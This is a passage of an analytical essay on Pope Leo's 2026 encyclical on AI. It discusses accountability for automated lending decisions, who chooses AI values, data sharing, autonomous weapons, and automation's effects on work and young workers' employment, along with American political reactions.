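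Then someone chose the cut-off. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants the software refuses 200, of whom 50 would have defaulted and 150 would have repaid. With a looser cut-off it refuses only 100, of whom 35 would have defaulted and 65 would have repaid. The looser cut-off gives loans to 85 more people who will repay them and 15 more who won't. The bank's managers have to decide how many reliable borrowers they are willing to turn away to avoid one bad loan, because calculation alone can't settle whether that trade is fair.

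*Address by Anna Rowlands* (2026) makes the general point that today's technologies "carry cultures and bear moral architectures". In the bank's case, that architecture is largely a target, a dataset and a cut-off.

In paragraph 105, Leo asks for accountability at every stage. That would mean the supplier answers for the data it used and the tests it ran, the bank's executives for buying the software and setting the cut-off, and the employee who handles complaints for reading the woman's file. This guards against the common situation in which the employee blames the computer, the bank blames the supplier, and the supplier says the model is a trade secret.

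US law already does some of this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. The woman might receive a letter citing "length of employment", which would tell her what counted against her but not why it should have. In hiring, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applicants, could proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. That is close to Leo's idea, because it keeps the supplier from leaving all the responsibility to its customer.

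Under paragraph 106, the bank can't be the only judge of its own software. An outside regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the neighbourhood or the employment gap, and compare the results. A slower pace might mean running the software silently alongside human loan officers for six months, and closely reviewing the cases where they disagree, before letting it refuse anyone.

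Human loan officers can be prejudiced too, and they are much harder to test than software. A regulator can run 10,000 fake applications through a program in an afternoon, but can't do that with a loan officer. If the software is fairer than the staff, each month of delay means the bank unfairly refuses some people who would have got loans. This is a strong objection to requiring a human to make every decision, but a much weaker one to Leo's demands, because the software's advantage only helps the woman if someone outside the bank tests it and can force a change.

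So an automated refusal could pass, but this one would fail if nobody could tell the woman why a gap in employment counted against her, if nobody she could reach had the authority to reverse the decision, or if the bank had chosen the cut-off without asking whom it would exclude. In any of these cases, the refusal would fail even if she would have missed a payment, because the bank would have treated her as a data point without anyone taking responsibility for doing so.

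The slower pace is harder to arrange between AI developers than inside one bank because of the pressures Olah listed. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A law that binds all labs removes that disadvantage, at least within one country, but it doesn't resolve the worry about China that Vance had raised with Douthat.

### Paragraph 107 and who chooses the values

AI developers' answer to much of this is alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values or intentions. In paragraph 107, as quoted by The Decoder, Leo replies that making AI more moral is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". His objection would apply even if alignment research succeeded completely.

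Even if a company could make its model follow any set of values perfectly, its employees would still have to decide how it should answer a teenager who wants to keep an abortion secret from her parents, or a warehouse worker wondering whether to join a strike. Newspapers, teachers and priests answer such questions too, but there are many of them and they disagree. When hundreds of millions of people consult a handful of models, what one office's employees consider reasonable can become the normal answer in countries they have never visited. Those employees may well be thoughtful, but nobody outside the company chose them or can remove them.

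The simplest response a developer can make is to publish the model's values, as Anthropic has done with Claude's constitution and OpenAI with its Model Spec. This is better than secrecy because outsiders can criticise the values and check the model's behaviour against them. If the model moralises to a user, for example, the user can find out whether the company intended that. But the company still writes the document and can rewrite it later, and publishing it gives the public no say in what it contains.

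OSV News' *What Is Anthropic?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first round of discussions included scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Scientific American quotes a participant who recalled Anthropic's staff saying, "These questions have become too big for us." The staff seem to have been sincere.

These meetings are still a weak answer to paragraph 107. Anthropic picked the guests, set the agenda and decided what to do with the advice. The Salt Lake Tribune reprint describes nondisclosure agreements and says Anthropic insisted on keeping key parts of many conversations confidential. At the launch, Olah asked for critics whom the labs' incentives can't sway. A company has ordinary reasons to protect unpublished research, but critics are less useful to everyone else when they can't repeat what the company told them.

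Developers have also asked the general public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The public's rules and Anthropic's own overlapped by roughly half. The following year Anthropic added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about as many people across several countries and changed some of its Model Spec in response. These projects come closer to what Leo wants because the participants were not hand-picked experts. But 1,000 people are a small sample of a worldwide user base, and in both cases the company made the final decision.

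A developer could instead let users or communities adjust the model's values, which fits subsidiarity rather well. A Catholic school and a secular one, for example, could each have an assistant that respects its outlook. But somebody must still set limits that no user can switch off, such as a refusal to help make a biological weapon, and choose the default settings, which most people will never change.

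Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept the principle. Wagman (2026) quotes him calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" and reports that he thinks AI leaders, himself included, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future. He and the Pope could still disagree about who should decide instead, and that question is a serious difficulty for paragraph 107.

Elected governments are the natural candidates, but in Anthropic's dispute with the US government over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, a few people at a private firm held to values close to the Pope's against an elected government. The Catholic theologians who backed Anthropic in court supported the wrong party if paragraph 107 meant that the most democratic body should always prevail.

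The Church doesn't believe that a vote makes a value true. Even a large and fair consultation could produce rules that treat some people as worth less than others, and Leo would reject them. He wants AI values that are correct about human dignity and a process in which a few people can't impose their own, though he could get one without the other. Asking for such a process is slightly awkward for the Church, because a small group of cardinals elects the pope. Rowlands told the audience that, according to the encyclical, the Church must also apply its social principles to itself if it is to be credible.

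Paragraph 107 is best read together with paragraph 106. Companies will keep writing the first draft of their models' values, since they train the models. But the law should set some limits on what they can choose, and people the companies don't pay should be able to inspect the result and force corrections. By that standard, publishing the values is necessary and public consultation is worthwhile, but together they meet perhaps half of it, because neither gives anyone outside the company the power to refuse the company's choices.

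### Concentrated power, shared data and "disarming" AI

Rowlands said that power over innovation once lay mostly with states but now belongs to "a few wealthy private actors" whose operations escape public scrutiny. She traced this concern to paragraph 93 of the encyclical, where Leo quotes the theologian Romano Guardini's remark that modern people have not learned to use power well. Leo warns of "new dependencies, exclusions, manipulations and inequalities" in paragraph 95, and discusses concentrated power and the sharing of data in paragraphs 108 and 109.

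His reasoning about data follows from the universal destination of goods. A company might use the records of two million patients to train a program that detects a rare cancer. No single record would be worth much without the others. The company deserves to earn something for its work, but the patients and the public hospitals that kept the records contributed too. It would be odd if the company could price the program out of their reach or stop every other researcher from learning from the same records.

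Unlike water from the village well, medical data doesn't run out as more researchers use it, which strengthens the case for sharing it. But the data is also private, so sharing it can't mean publishing it. A public body could hold the records and let approved researchers work on them under supervision, and the hospitals could demand cheap access to the finished program in return. Leo leaves the design of such arrangements to others.

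In paragraph 110, Pope Leo calls for AI to be "disarmed", and much of the news coverage led with that word. He told the audience that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He compared the task to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament and said that AI needed to be freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". Scientific American explained that disarming AI means dropping the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", not rejecting the technology.

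The word therefore covers much more than weapons. As Leo understands it, a bank that refuses loans by a secret formula would be using AI in an armed way. So would a company that sets the moral defaults for half the world because it owns the best model. Rowlands likewise said that the encyclical calls for turning dominating power into shared power.

Leo said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, which recalls the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear power. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because AI is harder to inspect. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but a model that helps a doctor read scans may also help an army pick targets, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it elsewhere. The large data centres used to train the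 most powerful models are easier to find, so inspections would most likely start there. The treaty is also an awkward precedent for someone worried about concentrated power, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

Leo then said that disarming isn't enough and that people must also build. He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he had served as a missionary, and said he had learned there that rebuilding also means repairing bonds and restoring trust. He told his listeners not to fear AI. Lushombo, who teaches theological ethics in California, suggested that AI could give people in poorer countries a voice they haven't had.

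### Human limits and the critique of transhumanism

In paragraphs 115 to 128, Leo challenges transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and weak memory, and posthumanism, some of whose advocates look forward to something that will replace humanity. This is part of the same argument as his points about loans and data, because people who measure human worth by performance will find that machines keep outperforming humans. Leo said at the launch that nobody can be reduced to "productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data".

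Fernández, who devoted his speech to these passages, said that Leo doesn't see every limitation as a defect. In paragraph 118 Leo writes that people often flourish through their limitations and not merely in spite of them. Because people are fragile, they need each other, and this leaves room for compassion and generosity. In paragraph 120 he argues that anyone who wanted to suppress pain entirely would have to "extinguish love as well", since those who love will suffer when they lose someone.

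In paragraphs 122 to 126, Leo's examples of what this limited humanity has achieved include Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, the Red Cross, the American civil rights movement, Nelson Mandela's choice to forgive, and the everyday sacrifices of parents and nurses. Beethoven was deaf by the time he finished the Ninth, which fits Leo's argument.

A transhumanist would object that glasses, vaccines and anaesthetics all overcome limits, and nobody thinks anaesthetics make a patient less loving. Fernández agreed that gratitude for medical technology is "beyond question", but he rejected making the removal of every limit the ultimate ideal. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which limits to keep. Someone can accept nearly everything in paragraph 120 and still want a drug that prevents dementia or adds ten healthy years.

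Leo accepts that people long to go beyond themselves. In paragraphs 127 and 128 he says the true way to do so is grace, God's free gift, which changes people without making them less human. That will persuade few readers who don't already believe in God. For them, his argument from equality is stronger. If a person's worth depended on ability, those who could afford enhancement would come to be worth more than those who couldn't. Catholic teaching on human dignity rules that out, and so do most secular ideas of human rights.

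### Decisions that no machine may take

Leo sets his firmest limit on AI in paragraphs 197 to 200, where he says people must not hand lethal or irreversible decisions to machines. The Decoder quotes his view that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". At the launch, he spoke of increasingly autonomous weapons that are practically impossible for anyone to govern. Because the principle covers irreversible decisions, it is broader than the weapons ban Francis had sought. It could also apply to a program that decides, without human judgement, when a hospital should stop treating a patient.

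If a bank's software wrongly refuses a customer a loan, someone can correct the mistake the next week, although she will have had a miserable few days. Nobody can reverse a mistaken missile strike, so accountability afterwards helps the victim much less, and human judgement has to come beforehand.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines don't panic or take revenge, and might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. Some defences also have to work faster than any person can. The crew of a ship under attack by a dozen missiles has seconds to respond. Shooting down a missile isn't the same as choosing to kill somebody, and Leo's principle seems to allow such a defence, provided that people decide in advance when to switch it on and what it may fire at.

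The claim about civilian deaths is harder to dismiss. If good evidence showed that an autonomous weapon killed half as many bystanders, refusing to use it would cost lives. Leo would have to answer that killing requires someone who can grasp what it means to take a life and who can be guilty of doing it wrongly. That answer depends on paragraph 99 more than anything else in his case does, though mainly on the claim that machines have no conscience. It also requires the human in charge to make the decision, which is demanding. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in ten minutes because the software has usually been right hasn't really made it.

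## What the encyclical says about work and inequality

Leo devotes 17 paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* (148 to 164) to work and the economy, compared with four on autonomous weapons. He argues that people need work for more than income, so a company or country that automates owes its workers more than compensation for losing their jobs.

### Work as a good beyond income

In the Vatican's English text, Leo takes up John Paul II's view that work is "the essential key" to the whole social question. He writes in paragraph 148 that through work people use their abilities, support their families and learn to build together what they could not build alone. Losing her job does not reduce a clerk's equal worth, but it takes away one of the main places where she can express it. Leo therefore says in paragraph 149 that financial help for the poor may be necessary in emergencies but "cannot become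 the sole response".

In paragraph 154, Leo imagines a technically advanced society that employs only a small fraction of its people. He thinks many would suffer from forced inactivity, with no responsibilities or daily tasks, even if everyone had enough to live on.

Social scientists have found some evidence for his view. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The men had plenty of free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books than before and walked more slowly down the street. They were also very poor, so it's hard to tell what the lack of work did by itself. Decades later, the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used a yearly survey of German men and found that losing a job reduced their happiness by much more than the lost income could explain.

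Another German finding fits Leo's view less well. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people who reached retirement became noticeably more satisfied once they could call themselves retired, even though their daily lives hardly changed. That suggests much of the harm in unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect. If so, a society could remove much of that harm, without finding anyone a job, if it stopped expecting every adult to have one.

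Leo partly recognizes this. At the end of paragraph 154 he says that where work shrinks or changes radically, people must rethink "the nature of work and its connection to citizenship", but he does little of this rethinking himself. An essayist on the Catholic opinion site Catholic Stand complains that Leo falls back on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the years of *Rerum Novarum* and of John Paul II's encyclical on work.

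I think the complaint is fair in the sense that a retired man who runs a children's football club has nearly everything Leo praises in paragraph 148 except a wage.

A parent at home with small children has most of these goods too. To argue for a duty to protect paid jobs, Leo must also assume that most adults can find these goods only through employment. That is roughly true of how people live now, but it could change.

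Cash also doesn't necessarily make people idle. From 2020 to 2023, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month, and they worked only about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. But those people had jobs to keep, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would respond in a country where the jobs have gone.

### Profit and the market

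In paragraph 152, Leo welcomes technology that relieves people of arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks. But he complains in paragraph 150 that it often makes workers keep up with a machine instead, while software monitors them and their skills decay.

Paragraph 152 also contains Leo's main rule. The protection of employment opportunities "must remain the general rule", and the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs". A general rule allows exceptions. A company that must automate to avoid bankruptcy isn't pursuing greater profits, and one that uses a robot for a single dangerous job isn't sacrificing jobs systematically. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, with a profitable firm seeking higher profits, and Leo's wording puts the burden of proof on that firm.

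In paragraph 161 he writes that expecting new technologies to help everyone automatically is "to ignore the evidence". He says the world's wealth has grown but become more concentrated, and that most people couldn't easily get the benefits of medical advances during the pandemic. In paragraph 163 he argues that societies can no longer leave the outcome "solely" to the market's invisible hand. He still sees a role for business, which he calls in paragraph 157 a possible vocation that creates wealth and improves lives.

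Leo supports redistribution, but in paragraph 162 he denies that justice can wait until the wealth exists. Many economists would instead have governments let markets produce as much as possible and then tax the winners to help the losers. Leo's objection rests on his view that work provides more than an income. A transfer can replace lost wages, but not the colleagues, skills and responsibility that a job can also provide.

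His proposals are short, and he drafts none of them as law:

- Companies that introduce automation or AI should take verifiable measures to protect workers' employment, retraining and participation, and should count the quality of work among their indicators of success (paragraph 156).
- Public policy should make training and job changes accessible to all, so that individuals don't bear the whole cost of adapting (paragraph 156).
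- Unions should open themselves to new kinds of employment, and work with politicians, businesses and scientists on shared rules, including international ones (paragraph 155).
- Policymakers need measures to set beside GDP, to show how laws affect the dignity of work, inequality and the environment (paragraph 159).
- Governments should use taxation, social protection and industrial policy to correct concentrations of wealth and power, and ask more of those who have more (paragraphs 162 and 164).

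Leo does not specify a tax rate or what to tax, which leaves room for specific proposals such as Khanna's planned tax on AI agents. In paragraph 153, he says that no universal solution exists and that countries and local communities must find their own.

### A firm that could automate 40 of its 100 clerks

Suppose a profitable company employs 100 invoice clerks at a cost of $60,000 each per year. New software could do the work of 40 of them for $900,000 a year. Replacing those 40 would save the company $2.4 million a year in staff costs, or $1.5 million after paying for the software.

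If the directors dismiss the 40 clerks next month and keep the money, they will clearly break the rule in paragraph 152. Generous severance pay would help the clerks, but it wouldn't meet Leo's standard, because it replaces only their income.

Under paragraph 156, the directors would need a plan that others can check. They would show it to the clerks or their union before it was final, and the clerks might well know which invoices the software will get wrong. Suppose 12 clerks leave every year anyway, and the company has 16 vacancies in customer service and fraud checking. It retrains 16 clerks for those posts at $10,000 each and cuts the other 24 posts over two years as people leave.

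Over those two years, the company pays for an average of 12 clerks it doesn't need, at a cost of $1.44 million. Retraining adds $160,000. The total, $1.6 million, equals about 13 months of the eventual savings. To make the plan verifiable, the company could let the union or an auditor see where each of the 40 clerks is a year later and what they are paid.

Many managers would consider that ordinary decency. Doing it is harder if few clerks leave, if there are no vacancies, or if a competitor dismisses its own 40 clerks at once and cuts its prices. A company in that position can't do much alone, which is a good reason for the shared rules Leo calls for in paragraph 155.

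Another drawback of the plan is that it protects current employees by leaving fewer jobs for outsiders. The company has filled 16 vacancies from inside and left 24 posts empty, so outsiders have lost 40 openings. A 22-year-old looking for a first office job won't appear in any count of dismissed workers. In paragraph 167 Leo calls job insecurity "particularly devastating" for the young, and in paragraph 169 he asks for realistic paths into work. But his test for companies in paragraph 156 is mostly about workers they already have.

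The text also gives no way to weigh the clerks' jobs against the benefits to customers. If the company passed on its whole saving to 200,000 customers, each would pay $7.50 less a year, and many people would think 40 livelihoods matter more. If the same software instead halved the price of a medical test that poor patients now go without, the choice would be much less obvious. Leo supports both the protection of employment (paragraph 152) and access to the benefits of innovation (paragraph 161), but he doesn't rank them or say whether the company may count new jobs that its lower prices help create elsewhere.

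### Young workers in the 2026 figures

American payrolls look much like that imaginary company's. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll firm ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 per cent from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, while in the other three it rose about 10 per cent. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. For every 100 such workers in November 2022, there were later 89 instead of 110.

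Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. Young workers in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them faster than others, so the shortfall among the young came from weaker hiring.

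The researchers also used data on whether people ask Claude to complete a task or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly asked it to complete tasks, but held steady or grew where they mostly asked for help.

Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed found a matching pattern in unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* reports that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people there were taking longer to find new jobs. Job advertisements show a similar trend. According to figures collected in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), entry-level postings in the United States were down 7.5 per cent on the year in May 2026, while senior postings were up 14.7 per cent. More hopefully, the same collection shows that by spring, employers planned to hire 5.6 per cent more new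 graduates from the class of 2026.

Evidence from other countries is broadly similar. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They looked at foreign branches of companies that adopted AI, where the decision to adopt is less likely to reflect local business conditions. Juniors became a smaller share of staff, but mainly because the branches took on more senior people. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found fewer permanent hires of young people in exposed occupations, but no significant difference in total employment between heavy users of AI and other firms.

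Other researchers have not found that AI is harming employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change the result. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), Yale's Budget Lab found no connection in October between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

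These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the payroll count of young programmers, but she isn't unemployed. She has lost the training and promotion that a programming job would have brought. That loss matters a lot on Leo's account of work, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure it.

### What AI caused and what came at the same time

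ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while American interest rates were rising fast and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring spree. Comparing employment before and after that month therefore mixes the effects of all three. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes the problem.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, present a comparison that complicates the case for blaming AI. Using public employment records, they measured how far young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind those in other industries, then subtracted the same gap among older workers. They found a relative decline of about 16 per cent by the end of 2025. The same calculation gave roughly 15 and 18 per cent for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, in which language models played no part.

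AI may still have contributed to the recent decline in young workers' employment. In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time their employment seems to have held up. The recent decline was also larger than was typical of periods without a downturn. It was as large as in a recession, though there was no recession to explain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They also report that the gap halved to about 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, and that with further controls it became too imprecise to rule out zero. Something other than AI may have been hurting graduate jobs. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education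 removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

The gap for young workers in exposed occupations kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which suggests that AI played a role. The gap also follows the kinds of work that people hand over to AI, which we wouldn't expect if interest rates were the cause. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get started in these occupations, but nobody yet knows how much of the 19 per cent gap it caused. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* called claims of harm to particular groups premature. By late 2026 there is stronger evidence of the pattern, but its cause remains uncertain.

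In paragraph 151, Leo calls the fear of a rapid contraction in jobs legitimate "in some contexts", a claim qualified enough to fit the evidence. In paragraph 153, he says that wealthy societies are already automating in a way that reduces their need for workers, but the American figures don't yet show this for the workforce as a whole.

### Pay, productivity and labour's share

In paragraph 151, Leo also writes of very high pay for a specialized minority alongside falling wages for many others. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) seems to support him. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They reported a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners were hit hardest, and there was no significant effect on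 top earners. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that employers had changed how many young workers they employed and not base pay. Edlich and Slok's biggest effect, 24.3 per cent, was for service workers, which calls for caution. Low-paid service workers got unusually large raises when employers were short of staff in 2021 and 2022, so a later return to normal could look like damage from AI. The payroll data are the better guide, though they leave out bonuses and cover a particular set of firms.

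The national figures show who gained more clearly than they show why. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's earlier estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was a little lower. Hourly pay after inflation rose only 0.7 per cent. Workers' pay and benefits came to 52.7 per cent of the sector's output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 per cent.

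Leo warns in paragraph 160 that income from capital risks replacing income from labour. These numbers are what one would expect if he were right, but they don't show that AI is the reason. Labour's share of income has been gradually falling since about 2000, and economists have blamed foreign competition, the growing weight of a few very profitable firms, and earlier kinds of automation. Productivity has grown 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, barely above its average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. The cause matters a great deal for designing a tax on AI, but less for Leo's argument about distribution, since workers are getting a smaller share either way.

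### The cost of slowing down

The main economic objection to Leo's position is that rules protecting jobs would make people poorer. In 1900 about four in ten American workers farmed, and now fewer than one in fifty do. If Congress had protected farm jobs, food would cost far more, and millions of people who became nurses, teachers or engineers would be working on farms. Small differences in growth also add up. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years if it grows at 2.3 per cent a year, but takes about 47 years at 1.5 per cent, the American rate between 2007 and 2019.

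Barrows is chief operating officer of the Acton Institute, a religious think tank that favours free markets. In *The Economics of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he calls the displacement of workers "an inevitable consequence of economic progress". But he admires the encyclical, and says economists can't be content to show that AI raises productivity or moves labour to a better use, because workers are not just another resource to optimize.

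Leo replies that he isn't asking anyone to stop. In paragraph 164 he says his criteria do not curb innovation but make it "civilized and humane". That reply is a bit too easy, because the invoice company would spend $1.6 million that it could have invested or passed on to customers, and some companies facing such a bill would put off automating. He would do better to admit these effects and defend his criteria anyway.

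Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s, and found that six years later they still earned about a quarter less than they would have otherwise. So a change can benefit the country while some workers earn less for years. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that some automation, which they call "so-so" technology, brings little gain to offset such losses. With self-checkout tills, a common example, the shop needs fewer cashiers, but customers do the scanning and groceries are hardly any cheaper. They also argue that American taxes favour equipment and software over workers, which encourages firms to automate even when a machine is no better than a person. Removing that bias would save some jobs without making the country poorer.

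No official can reliably tell useful automation from the so-so kind in advance. Strict rules against dismissal also make employers slower to hire, as is well known from southern Europe, and young people wait longest for jobs. Since the damage in the American data also seems to fall on the young, this should worry anyone who would turn paragraph 152 into law.

Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, but the state pays substantial unemployment benefits and helps with retraining. This fits Leo's demand that individuals not bear the whole burden of change better than it fits his general rule about protecting employment. Meng and Chen report that Danish researchers have found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that adopted AI, though that may have nothing to do with Danish labour policy. The invoice company could dismiss its 40 clerks under such a system, provided that it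 and its competitors paid enough tax to support and retrain them. But the system depends on other jobs being available, so it would offer much less to the society Leo imagines in paragraph 154, where most people no longer have paid work.

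## How Washington and the technology industry answered the encyclical

Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* on Memorial Day, a US public holiday, and the first political reactions came the next morning. American politicians mostly picked out the passages they already agreed with. They spoke about weapons and children, and said much less about who should own data or whether a profitable company may replace its clerks.

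### Vance, Burgum and the administration

JD Vance told NBC News on 26 May that he had read only "bits and pieces" of the letter but that it sounded "very profound". According to America Magazine (2026), he was also glad that Leo had discussed just war theory, the Church's traditional conditions for a moral war, and thought new technology meant that "you have to update" it. Leo went further, writing that people have too often used the theory to justify any war at all and that it "is now outdated", though he kept a right of self-defence in the strictest sense. The difference matters to a government defending a war, because an updated theory can still be used to justify one. Vance had appealed to the theory himself in April, during the quarrel over Iran.

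Two days later Vance told 931 graduating cadets at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado that his biggest worry about AI was how it would change warfare, and that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Roundup*, reported that he wanted to "endorse" the Pope's concerns and told the cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers. PBS News (2026) also took the speech as an endorsement of Leo's message. But as National Catholic Register's *Vance, Echoing Pope Leo's Encyclical, Says Decisions About Life and Death* (2026) pointed out, Vance also told the cadets that Americans are unique in waging war justly, and Leo had recently implied that the war in Iran was not just.

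Vance's sentence was probably the clearest support that any senior American official gave to a specific demand in the encyclical. It sounds stricter than the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and so leaves room for a weapon that picks its own targets once a commander has switched it on. But Vance announced no change of policy, and his words did not commit the government to anything. The speech was also hard to reconcile with his administration's punishment of Anthropic over autonomous weapons. A defender could say that the Pentagon only wanted to make the rule on such weapons itself instead of accepting it from a supplier, but Vance could have announced that rule in the speech and did not.

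Other members of the administration were less polite. On 26 May the Fox host Maria Bartiromo asked Interior Secretary Doug Burgum why the Pope was commenting on AI. Burgum replied that he hadn't known "tech editorializing" was part of the Pope's role, according to Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for 'Editorializing' About AI*. In the same appearance he promoted new data centres and blamed the protests against them on "foreign-directed propaganda". But Catholic World Report's *Pope's AI warnings come as Americans grapple with data center expansions* cites a March Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Weirton Daily Times (2026) concluded that Trump's cabinet wasn't necessarily united on the encyclical.

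### Congress, the bishops and a statehouse in Minnesota

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told OSV News that she was glad the Pope had called for action to protect minors from AI. She connected this with the Take It Down Act, which she called "a vital first step". The law, passed with support from both parties, penalizes people who publish sexual images of others without consent, including AI-generated ones. Federal enforcement began a few days before the encyclical came out.

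On 17 June three theologians briefed congressional staff and others at the Capitol, in a session hosted by two Catholic healthcare bodies and co-sponsored by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. The panel included Charles Camosy, who had organized the court brief supporting Anthropic. Another panellist, Daniel Daly of Boston College, responded to developers' predictions that work will become optional by saying that for Leo "a world without work is not a utopia; it is a nightmare". Boston College's *Congressional briefing on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* reports that Daly judged from the attendance and the questions that policymakers were taking the encyclical seriously. He may well be right, but the people who chose to attend are not a representative sample of Congress.

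Anthony Granado, who moderated the briefing and lobbies Congress for the bishops, called the Kids Online Safety Act a "good start" in National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. The bill would make social media and messaging platforms add protections for minors and give parents more control. It had 76 co-sponsors from both parties but had been stuck in the Senate since 2025. The same article describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would make employers report jobs lost to AI. Those reports would provide some of the evidence economists lack about why young people are struggling to get hired.

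Both bills predate the encyclical. Their supporters could now cite the pope, but a bill with 76 co-sponsors doesn't obviously lack moral support, and another endorsement probably wouldn't get it to a vote.

State politics may offer more room for Leo's ideas. Legislative staff in Minnesota asked the chaplain of the state's Catholic Conference to lead a study group on the encyclical. The conference had backed a new state law requiring parental consent for children under 16 to open social media accounts, as well as a proposed ban on recreational chatbots for minors, which failed. Its director, Jason Adkins, also worried that health insurers could use AI to refuse treatment based on probabilities, without anyone looking at the patient. Leo has raised the same concern about automated decisions.

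### Quiet companies and outspoken critics

The companies mostly kept quiet. "The Grand Humbling", an article in *Letters from Leo*, a newsletter that openly supports the Pope, found no response in the first week from Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Elon Musk. Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, shared the encyclical's full text and answered one excerpt with "yes". On the day it was published, Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience that people would one day buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like electricity or water. He wasn't talking about the encyclical, but Leo would probably dislike the idea strongly.

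The newsletter suggests that the executives hope to outlast the Pope. They may instead have avoided taking a position because disagreeing with a popular pope would annoy customers, and agreeing would mean having to explain later why their companies hadn't done what he asked.

People outside the largest companies disagreed with the encyclical more openly. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before leaving the White House, thought machines smarter than people would bring "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". He thought Leo avoided the subject by insisting that AI cannot really think or feel. He wished the Church had asked what gives human life meaning in such a world, instead of acting as a "European technocratic regulatory advocate".

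Ball has a point about paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems don't understand what they produce. But Leo also argues that a person's worth never came from being the most intelligent, so a more intelligent machine can't take it away. His case would have been stronger if he had led with this argument, because it doesn't depend on machines lacking intelligence.

Yuval Levin, a conservative scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, complained that Leo defined AI mostly by what it isn't and didn't deal adequately with its breakthrough in language. Matthew Walther, a Catholic editor, instead called AI "unambiguously evil" in the New York Times and thought Leo naive for trying to manage it.

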